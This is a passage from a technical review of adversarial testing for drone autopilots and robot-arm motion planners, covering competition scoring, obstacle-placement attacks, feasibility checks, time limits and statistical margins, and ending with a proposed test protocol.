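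*Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (Shrinah, Bennett and Eder, 2026) describes the rules and scoring of every edition of the competition so far. The boxes must stand inside a 70 by 40 metre area and may not overlap. In 2026, each program could run up to 100 simulations per mission during its search, half the 2024 limit. It then submitted its tests, and up to 20 counted towards the score.

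According to Khatiri (2024), the measure of a test is the drone's minimum distance from the obstacles. The organisers fly each test three times, and each flight earns 5 points if the drone comes within 25 centimetres of a box, 2 points if it comes within a metre and 1 point if it comes within 1.5 metres. The score for a test is

10 × average points / (number of boxes² × average flight time in minutes)

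Under this formula, a test scores much higher if it uses fewer obstacles. If two boxes bring the drone within 20 centimetres of a box on every flight, and each flight takes two minutes, the test scores 6.25. With four boxes and the same result, it would score only 1.56.

In 2026, these scores accounted for half of the overall ranking. A quarter depended on how varied the box layouts were and another quarter on how varied the resulting flight paths were. Without a reward for variety, a program could find one good layout and submit 20 slightly different copies.

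Shrinah and colleagues recalculated the 2026 results for three missions. They combined the entrants from the two events, which rank participants separately, and added their own program, so the table is not an official ranking. A test is critical if the drone's average minimum distance is below 1.5 metres. The last column combines the rankings, and lower is better.

| Program | Critical tests, mission CS2 | Critical tests, mission CS4 | Critical tests, mission CS5 | Combined rank |
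|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 20 of 20 | 4 of 16 | 19 of 20 | 5.50 |
| Shrinah and colleagues | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 6.50 |
| TLQD | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 8.25 |
| Surrealist | 17 of 20 | 4 of 13 | 0 of 20 | 9.75 |

Critical tests include near misses as well as crashes, so programs with the same number of critical tests can have very different scores. In mission CS5, the top two programs each had 19 critical tests, but Intelligent-UAV-Gen scored 25.3 for them and Shrinah and colleagues' program scored 10.9. The winner's tests must have brought the drone closer to the boxes, used fewer boxes or led to shorter flights.

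The limit on simulations matters because each one can take several minutes. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) describes an earlier program that saved time with a simplified simulator. This simulator used the drone's own planner to estimate the flight path and ran about ten times as fast as the full simulation. Shrinah and colleagues' newer program instead uses a neural network to predict how close the drone will come to two boxes, and runs the full simulation only for the most promising layouts.

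When the network was used, 375 of 900 simulations (42 per cent) were critical, compared with 10 per cent without it. The 900 exclude the 2,716 simulations that Shrinah and colleagues ran to train the network. Like Tang and colleagues' heatmap, the network therefore saves time only if a tester reuses it often enough.

Reusing the network worked less well on missions that differed from the training mission, in which the drone crossed the area once in a straight line. On new layouts for that mission, the network's typical error was 0.5 metres. It rose to 0.7 metres on another mission with one crossing, and to about 1.4 metres on missions with two or three. An error of 1.4 metres is almost as large as the 1.5-metre threshold for a critical test.

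The program also produced the most varied box layouts on all three missions but some of the least varied flight paths. Many of its layouts may therefore have exposed the same weakness in the autopilot, so counting failing layouts could greatly overstate the number of distinct faults.

The competition doesn't show which part of the drone's software failed. The drone finds obstacles with its cameras, so it may fly too close to a box because it saw the box late, or because it saw the box correctly but planned a tight turn around it. Flights on which the drone gets stuck also receive little attention. Shrinah and colleagues recorded 73 flights that exceeded the 500-second time limit and listed them separately from the critical tests. In a test of a robot arm's planner, such time-outs would be the main result.

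### Robotaxis and traffic cones

Wan and colleagues cite a video of a Waymo driverless taxi that got stuck for more than ten minutes in a construction zone because of traffic cones that did not block the road. The car twice called remote staff, who made the situation worse, and a roadside team eventually had to come. According to its display, the car had detected its surroundings correctly, so Wan and colleagues suspect the planner, but there was no official report on the cause. Nothing suggests that anyone had placed the cones to stop the car.

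In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped driverless Waymo and Cruise taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars did not move until someone took the cones off. The protesters did not need to know anything about the planner or calculate where to put the cones.

A cone on the bonnet touches the car and stands in view of its sensors, though it does not block the road. If the software treats the cone as a solid obstacle, it counts the car as already in collision, so no collision-free path can start from there. A separate safety rule that stops the car when something covers a sensor would also keep it still, and an onlooker could not tell which was the cause. In either case, a longer search for a route would not have got the car moving, and staying still is a sensible response to an unknown object on the bonnet.

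The same trick might work on a robot arm. If someone hung a bag on the arm and the camera added it to the map as an obstacle, the start configuration would be in collision and every planner would fail. Tang and colleagues exclude such attacks by requiring obstacles to be a minimum distance from the start configuration, but a saboteur would have no reason to follow that rule.

### What carries over to robot arms

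The failures caused by safety margins carry over most directly to robot arms. If an arm's link is 12 centimetres across and the planner adds a 2-centimetre margin on each side, the planner needs a gap of 16 centimetres. Two boxes 15 centimetres apart would therefore stop it, although the link would fit between them with 1.5 centimetres to spare on each side. An attacker who knows the margin can leave gaps that look passable and still make every attempt fail. As with the cars, a smaller margin would let the arm through but increase the risk of contact.

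Planning invariants could also help test robot arms. One possible invariant is that the planner must succeed as long as every added box stays clear of a recorded path's swept volume and the margin around it. A search like PlanFuzz could then look for boxes that meet this condition but still make the planner fail. For a sampling-based planner, the search would need a measure of progress such as planning time, because no single comparison in the code decides the outcome.

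Szvoren and colleagues' search is harder to transfer to an RRT. A* returns a route of the same length every time it runs on the same map, so the attacker needs only one run per obstacle position. An RRT's path varies between runs, so the attacker would have to average many runs for each position and would have no single original path to follow when choosing positions.

The trap attack requires a robot that reacts continuously to nearby objects, whereas a conventional arm plans a complete movement in advance. Some newer arms do react continuously. Yang and colleagues' system, for example, shifts the arm's goal away from approaching objects, so a person might be able to hold the arm off indefinitely by keeping a hand near the target. Someone couldn't lure a bolted-down arm into a pothole but could try to steer it into a cramped posture from which it can't easily continue.

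It is unclear whether anyone has deliberately used obstacles to attack an industrial arm's planner outside a laboratory. In Tang and colleagues' laboratory trial on the Rokae arm, the researchers obstructed their own robot. Real attacks could be mistaken for accidents. A factory could make an investigation possible by saving the planner's map whenever planning fails. Engineers could then rerun the planner on the saved map, remove one object at a time and see whether the same kind of obstruction kept returning.

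## What a falling success rate measures

A saved map lets an engineer find out why one plan failed, but it is less obvious what a success rate over thousands of plans describes. Tang and colleagues write that attacks like theirs quantify "the intrinsic robustness of planning algorithms", but their abstract attributes the robustness to robotic manipulation as a whole. Manipulation involves the arm, the task and the room as well as the planning algorithm, which a developer can replace.

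### The case for a robustness score

A planner's average success rate in random clutter can hide severe weaknesses. In one of Tang and colleagues' scenes, RRT succeeded in 94 per cent of attempts with five randomly placed boxes, but in none when the five boxes were placed adversarially.

Budget-to-failure is the number of obstacles needed to lower the success rate to a stated level. It can also rank planners that all have a success rate of zero with five boxes placed using the heatmap. Tang and colleagues think it is often more informative for safety evaluations than the success rate at a fixed number of obstacles.

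The heatmap attack also makes the comparison fairer, because every planner faces the same boxes and none of them helped to choose the positions.

### What a perfect planner would score

Imagine a planner that instantly finds a path whenever one exists. It still fails once the boxes block every path. Its budget-to-failure is therefore the smallest number of boxes that can do so, B_block, which depends on the arm, the start, the goal region, the room and the rules of placement. No real planner can do better against an attacker who always finds the best placement:

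B_planner ≤ B_block

A better algorithm could close the gap between the two numbers. If an ordinary planner keeps finding paths until B_block, it has matched the perfect planner, and its score reflects only the arm and its surroundings.

Tang and colleagues' counts fit this pattern. In Scene 2, the heatmap attack needed 1.1 boxes to reduce BKPIECE's success rate to 60 per cent and 3.1 to reduce PRM*'s to the same level. It needed 4.5 boxes to stop BKPIECE completely and 4.9 to stop PRM*. The planners differed by two boxes while paths remained, but by less than half a box at complete failure. The intermediate levels are therefore more informative about the algorithms, although the ranking varies by scene. At the 60 per cent level, PRM* withstood the most boxes in Scene 2 and the fewest in Scene 3.

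When a test covers many tasks, its overall success rate is the product of two numbers:

success rate = F × S

The overall success rate is the product of F, the share of tasks that are feasible, and S, the planner's success rate on those tasks. A drop in either factor can cut the overall rate from 90 to 45 per cent, and a better planner would help much more if S had fallen than if F had.

Tang and colleagues conclude by suggesting a narrower use for the attack, as a diagnostic tool that shows where feasibility is concentrated and how quickly it collapses. This use describes the arm and its workspace, so the score does not have to measure any property of an algorithm, but we would still need to know whether the boxes blocked every path.

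### Adding obstacles that leave a path

A tester can confirm that each task has a solution before the planners attempt it. Zhuang, Ru and colleagues (2026) did this in *Masked Generative Motion Planning with Geometry-Guided Token Search* to test a learned planner called MGMP. MGMP assembles a path from short pieces of motion learned from solved tasks. If the path hits something, MGMP identifies the pieces responsible and tries others that its network rates as likely, keeping a replacement only if the path improves. This lets it switch to a different route, while an optimiser mostly bends the route it already has.

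The tests used a simulated seven-joint Kuka arm among four boxes, and a pair of such arms among five. Zhuang and colleagues then added more boxes at random positions. For each task in these fuller scenes, they first gave the planner BIT* up to 60 seconds to find a path. BIT* draws random configurations in batches and searches the most promising first. Each test had 1,000 tasks in 50 scenes, and conventional planners had five seconds per task. The table gives success rates in per cent.

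| Planner | One arm, usual boxes | One arm, added boxes | Two arms, usual boxes | Two arms, added boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGMP | 97 | 96 | 96 | 84 |
| BIT* | 97 | 95 | 85 | 63 |
| CHOMP (optimiser) | 89 | 77 | 81 | 68 |
| PBD (learned) | 93 | 76 | 79 | 51 |
| MπNets (learned) | 85 | 52 | 61 | 29 |
| RRT* | 64 | 65 | 44 | 30 |

With added boxes, every failure means that the planner missed a path or returned one that failed the final collision check, so the success rate measures how well the planner works. With one arm, the success rates of CHOMP and MπNets differed by 4 percentage points among the usual boxes and by 25 points among the added ones. Both rates would have been zero if the boxes had blocked every path.

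The comparison is slightly uneven because MGMP, PBD and CHOMP produced 20 candidate paths per task and succeeded if any was valid, while BIT* and RRT* returned only one. Zhuang and colleagues also describe the 60-second check only for the scenes with changed obstacles. If the usual scenes included some infeasible tasks, the table understates the effect of the added boxes, which might be why RRT* gained a point with one arm.

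A second test comes closer to an attack. In 500 problems with one arm, Zhuang and colleagues took a valid route and moved one obstacle to block it, while making sure that a very different route stayed open. Each method had to start from the blocked route and repair it. MGMP succeeded in 82 per cent of cases, and the optimisers STOMP and CHOMP in 57 and 46 per cent. One well-chosen obstacle can therefore defeat an optimiser about half the time even when a path remains. But the rules did not let any method plan a new route from scratch, which an operator would normally try next.

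### What the 60-second check leaves out

The check can discard feasible tasks whose only solution runs through a very narrow passage, and those are the tasks an adversary would look for. Zhuang and colleagues do not report how many tasks failed the check.

BIT* was also tested on the tasks it had been used to filter. The filter removed any task that BIT* could not solve in 60 seconds, even if another planner could have solved it in one second, so these failures did not lower BIT*'s success rate. MGMP may benefit too, because it was trained on paths that BIT* had computed.

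Another benchmark shows how much can depend on the choice of checker. In *PrismPlan*, Wu, Liu and Wang (2026) ran six planners on 1,800 problems for three robots, allowing two seconds per problem. All six used the same collision-checking code on a graphics processor, so none had an advantage in checking speed. For one of the robots, which had two arms and 14 joints in total, 272 problems had collision-free goals. pRRTC, a parallel version of RRT-Connect, solved 90 per cent of these, while MIT*, an optimising planner related to BIT*, solved none.

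Wu, Liu and Wang checked that this was not a programming error. OMPL's version of MIT* also failed on all 30 problems they sampled, even with ten seconds each. They tried many settings of their own version on 60 problems, and it never solved one within two seconds. A tester who had used MIT* to check feasibility would have found no path for any of about 245 problems that pRRTC solved. Even if one planner fails every time, over many runs and settings, that is weak evidence that no path exists.

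The filter is also separate from the choice of obstacles. Zhuang and colleagues added random boxes, so their results do not show how the planners perform under the worst placement that leaves a path. A tester could compute boxes with the heatmap attack and then run the same kind of check.

### How the time limit shapes the result

BIT* solved 63 per cent of the two-arm tasks with added boxes within five seconds. It had found a path for every one of these tasks when given up to 60 seconds, so the other 37 per cent failed because of the time limit and chance, not a lack of paths.

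A five-second limit is also much stricter for some planners than for others. *Motions in Microseconds via Vectorized Sampling-Based Planning* (Thomason, Kingston and Kavraki, 2023) introduced VAMP, which speeds up the collision checks that take most of a sampling-based planner's time. VAMP uses modern processors' ability to apply one instruction to several numbers at once. It tests several configurations, spread along a movement, in about the time it would take to test one, so the planner usually detects a collision sooner. Even on a small computer that uses at most 7 watts, VAMP was 20 to 50 times as fast as the older planners on a desktop processor. According to *Think Fast and Far* (2026), such methods can compute tens of thousands of plans per second.

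Other groups use graphics processors. *pRRTC* (2025) reports average speed-ups of up to six times over the best earlier planners on constrained reaching tasks, and a fivefold reduction in planning-time variance. Sundaralingam, Murali and Birchfield (2026), in *cuRoboV2*, describe an optimiser that starts from many initial guesses in parallel.

| Planner | Robot | Planning time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
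| RRT | One arm, 7 joints | About 500 ms on average, with one random box | Tang and colleagues |
| VAMP | Fetch, 8 joints | At most 25 ms for 95% of problems | Thomason and colleagues |
| pRRTC | One arm, 7 joints | 11 ms (median) | Wu, Liu and Wang |
| pRRTC | Two arms, 14 joints | 50 ms (median) | Wu, Liu and Wang |
| cuRobo | One arm, 7 joints | 36 ms (75th percentile) | Sundaralingam and colleagues |
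| cuRoboV2 | One arm, 7 joints | 48 ms (75th percentile) | Sundaralingam and colleagues |

The problems and computers differ, so the table shows only rough magnitudes. Planning for a humanoid that has to keep its balance is harder, and most planners for such constrained movements take from hundreds of milliseconds to tens of seconds. *Vectorizing Projection in Manifold-Constrained Motion Planning for Real-Time Whole-Body Control* (2026) reports an average below 12 milliseconds for one such task.

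A limit of five seconds is about ten times what RRT needed on average and about 450 times pRRTC's median. The narrow-passage model shows what this can do to a success rate. Suppose that the boxes leave a gap which a slow planner finds in 10 per cent of its five-second attempts. A planner that draws 50 times as many samples in the same time would find it with a probability of

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995

The same scene would then look almost impassable with the slow planner and easy with the fast one. If there were no gap, both planners would score zero. Tang and colleagues did not test a planner this fast, so running one in their five-box scenes would be a quick way to look for remaining paths.

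Extra time does not help every planner. When Wu, Liu and Wang halved the time limit to one second for the seven-joint arm, pRRTC solved exactly the same problems, and no planner's success rate changed by more than 4 points. CHOMP solved the same 80 of 800 problems at either limit. It always starts from the same straight line and follows the same steps, so more time does not help once it is stuck. These problems contained no adversarial boxes, and adding them could make the limit matter more.

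A run may end for a reason other than the stated time limit. Wu, Liu and Wang found other stopping rules in four of their six planners. STOMP and CHOMP stopped after a fixed number of iterations, which took only about 1 per cent of the intended time. This was not apparent from the results, in which the planners just looked fast and weak. In an earlier run, an unrelated desktop application slowed the computer so much that one planner solved 13 fewer problems and another's success rate halved in the most cluttered scenes. Boxes placed by an attacker could have produced a similar drop.

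A planner's success rate also depends on what counts as a valid path. Sundaralingam and colleagues tested planners on 2,600 problems. When they counted any collision-free path within the joints' speed and acceleration limits, cuRobo succeeded in 99.8 per cent of cases. When the arm also had to carry 3 kilograms without exceeding the strength of its motors, cuRobo's success rate fell to 77.1 per cent, with no added obstacles. CuRoboV2, which takes motor strength into account while planning, stayed at 99.7 per cent.

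### Five hundred runs on three scenes

Even with a fixed time limit, a measured success rate is an estimate. For n independent attempts with a success rate of p, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 500 attempts and a success rate of 80 per cent, the margin of error is 3.5 percentage points. The margin for the difference between two such rates is √2 times as large, about 5 points. This affects some of Tang and colleagues' results with one box. In Scene 1, for example, BKPIECE's success rate was 66.4 per cent with the heatmap box and 71.6 per cent with the box from the best search. That difference of 5.2 points is within its margin of 5.7, so chance could account for it.

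When every attempt fails, this formula gives a margin of zero. The limit of about 0.6 per cent on the true success rate after 500 straight failures comes from a different one:

(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.006

If the true rate is at this limit, then under the narrow-passage model a planner with 50 times as many samples per attempt would succeed about 26 per cent of the time. Zero successes in 500 attempts therefore rules out a path that this planner often finds in five seconds, but there could still be one that a faster planner would find fairly regularly.

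These margins apply only to the scene in which the attempts took place. Tang and colleagues made five scenes and give figures for three that they consider representative. With three heatmap boxes, PRM* succeeded in 38.6, 60.8 and 47.4 per cent of attempts. The average is 49 per cent, and if the only uncertainty came from the 1,500 attempts, its margin would be 2.5 points. But a reader who wants to know about other scenes has a sample of three. The standard deviation between the scenes is 11 points, which gives a margin of

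4.30 × 11.2 / √3 ≈ 28 points

where 4.30 replaces 1.96 because three scenes give only a rough estimate of how much scenes vary. The average over similar scenes could then be anywhere from about 21 to 77 per cent. Even this assumes that the three scenes are a random sample, which they are not.

More attempts in the same scenes would hardly narrow this range, but more scenes would. If scenes vary as much as these three, the same 1,500 attempts spread over 150 scenes, ten in each, would give a margin of about 3 points. In the worst case, where the attempts in each scene either all succeed or all fail, the margin would be 8 points.

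Other benchmarks suggest that success rates depend heavily on the scene. In Wu, Liu and Wang's tests with the seven-joint arm, five of the six planners solved at least 97 of 100 problems that involved reaching into an open box. When the arm had to reach into a cage, the six planners solved 100, 74, 44, 26, 10 and 0. A tester who used only box scenes would have concluded that most of these planners were equally good. In Zhuang and colleagues' two-arm test with added boxes, BIT*'s success rate had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points between scenes, while chance alone would produce about 11 with 20 tasks per scene.

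Tang and colleagues' tables also lack a baseline without added obstacles. In Scene 1, BKPIECE succeeded in 77 per cent of attempts with one random box and 79 per cent with five, so it may well have failed in about a fifth of attempts with no box at all. Tang and colleagues report that random placement needed 1.0 boxes to bring the planner's success rate down to 80 per cent, but the true number may be zero. Without the baseline, readers cannot tell how much of a planner's failure rate the first box caused.

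### A test protocol

A test that separates the planner from its surroundings could work as follows:

1. **Choose the scenes in advance.** Generate at least 150 scenes of several kinds, each with its own start and goal region, and keep all of them in the results. Include tight spaces as well as open tables.
2. **Run two controls.** Test every planner without added boxes, then with random boxes of the same number and size in the same permitted region as the attack. The obstacle-free run shows how often the planner fails anyway, and the random run shows how much the positions matter.
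3. **Record times up to a long limit.** Let each attempt run for up to 60 seconds and save the time at which the planner first finds a valid path. One set of runs then gives the success rate at one second, five seconds and any other limit up to 60. Use an otherwise idle computer and check that nothing except the clock ends a failed run.
4. **Look for a path by other means.** In every scene where all attempts failed, run several different planners for much longer, including a fast one and one that concentrates its samples near obstacles. Check any path they find at a fine spacing. If they find none, try to prove that none exists. Li and Dantam managed this in about a minute for six joints, and for a seven-joint arm a proof for the first few joints may be enough.
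5. **Count three kinds of scene.** Some have a known path, some have an infeasibility proof, and some have neither. Failures in the first group are missed paths, and failures in the second are correct. The third group should remain undetermined.

With ten attempts per scene, the attack and the two controls need 4,500 attempts per planner. Tang and colleagues made the same number with RRT for each number of boxes, but in three scenes. If every attempt lasted the full minute, each planner would need 75 hours on one computer, but most attempts in the controls would end much sooner.

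Suppose a tester puts five attack boxes in each of 150 scenes. The checks find a path in 60 scenes, prove that 70 have none and leave 20 undetermined. Planner A succeeds in 540 attempts and planner B in 240, all in the 60 scenes with a known path.

| Success rate | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Over all 150 scenes | 36% | 16% |
| Over the 60 scenes with a known path | 90% | 40% |
| If the 20 undetermined scenes also have a path | 68% | 30% |

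Both planners look fragile in the first row. The other two rows show that A finds 68 to 90 per cent of the paths it could have found, while B misses most of them.
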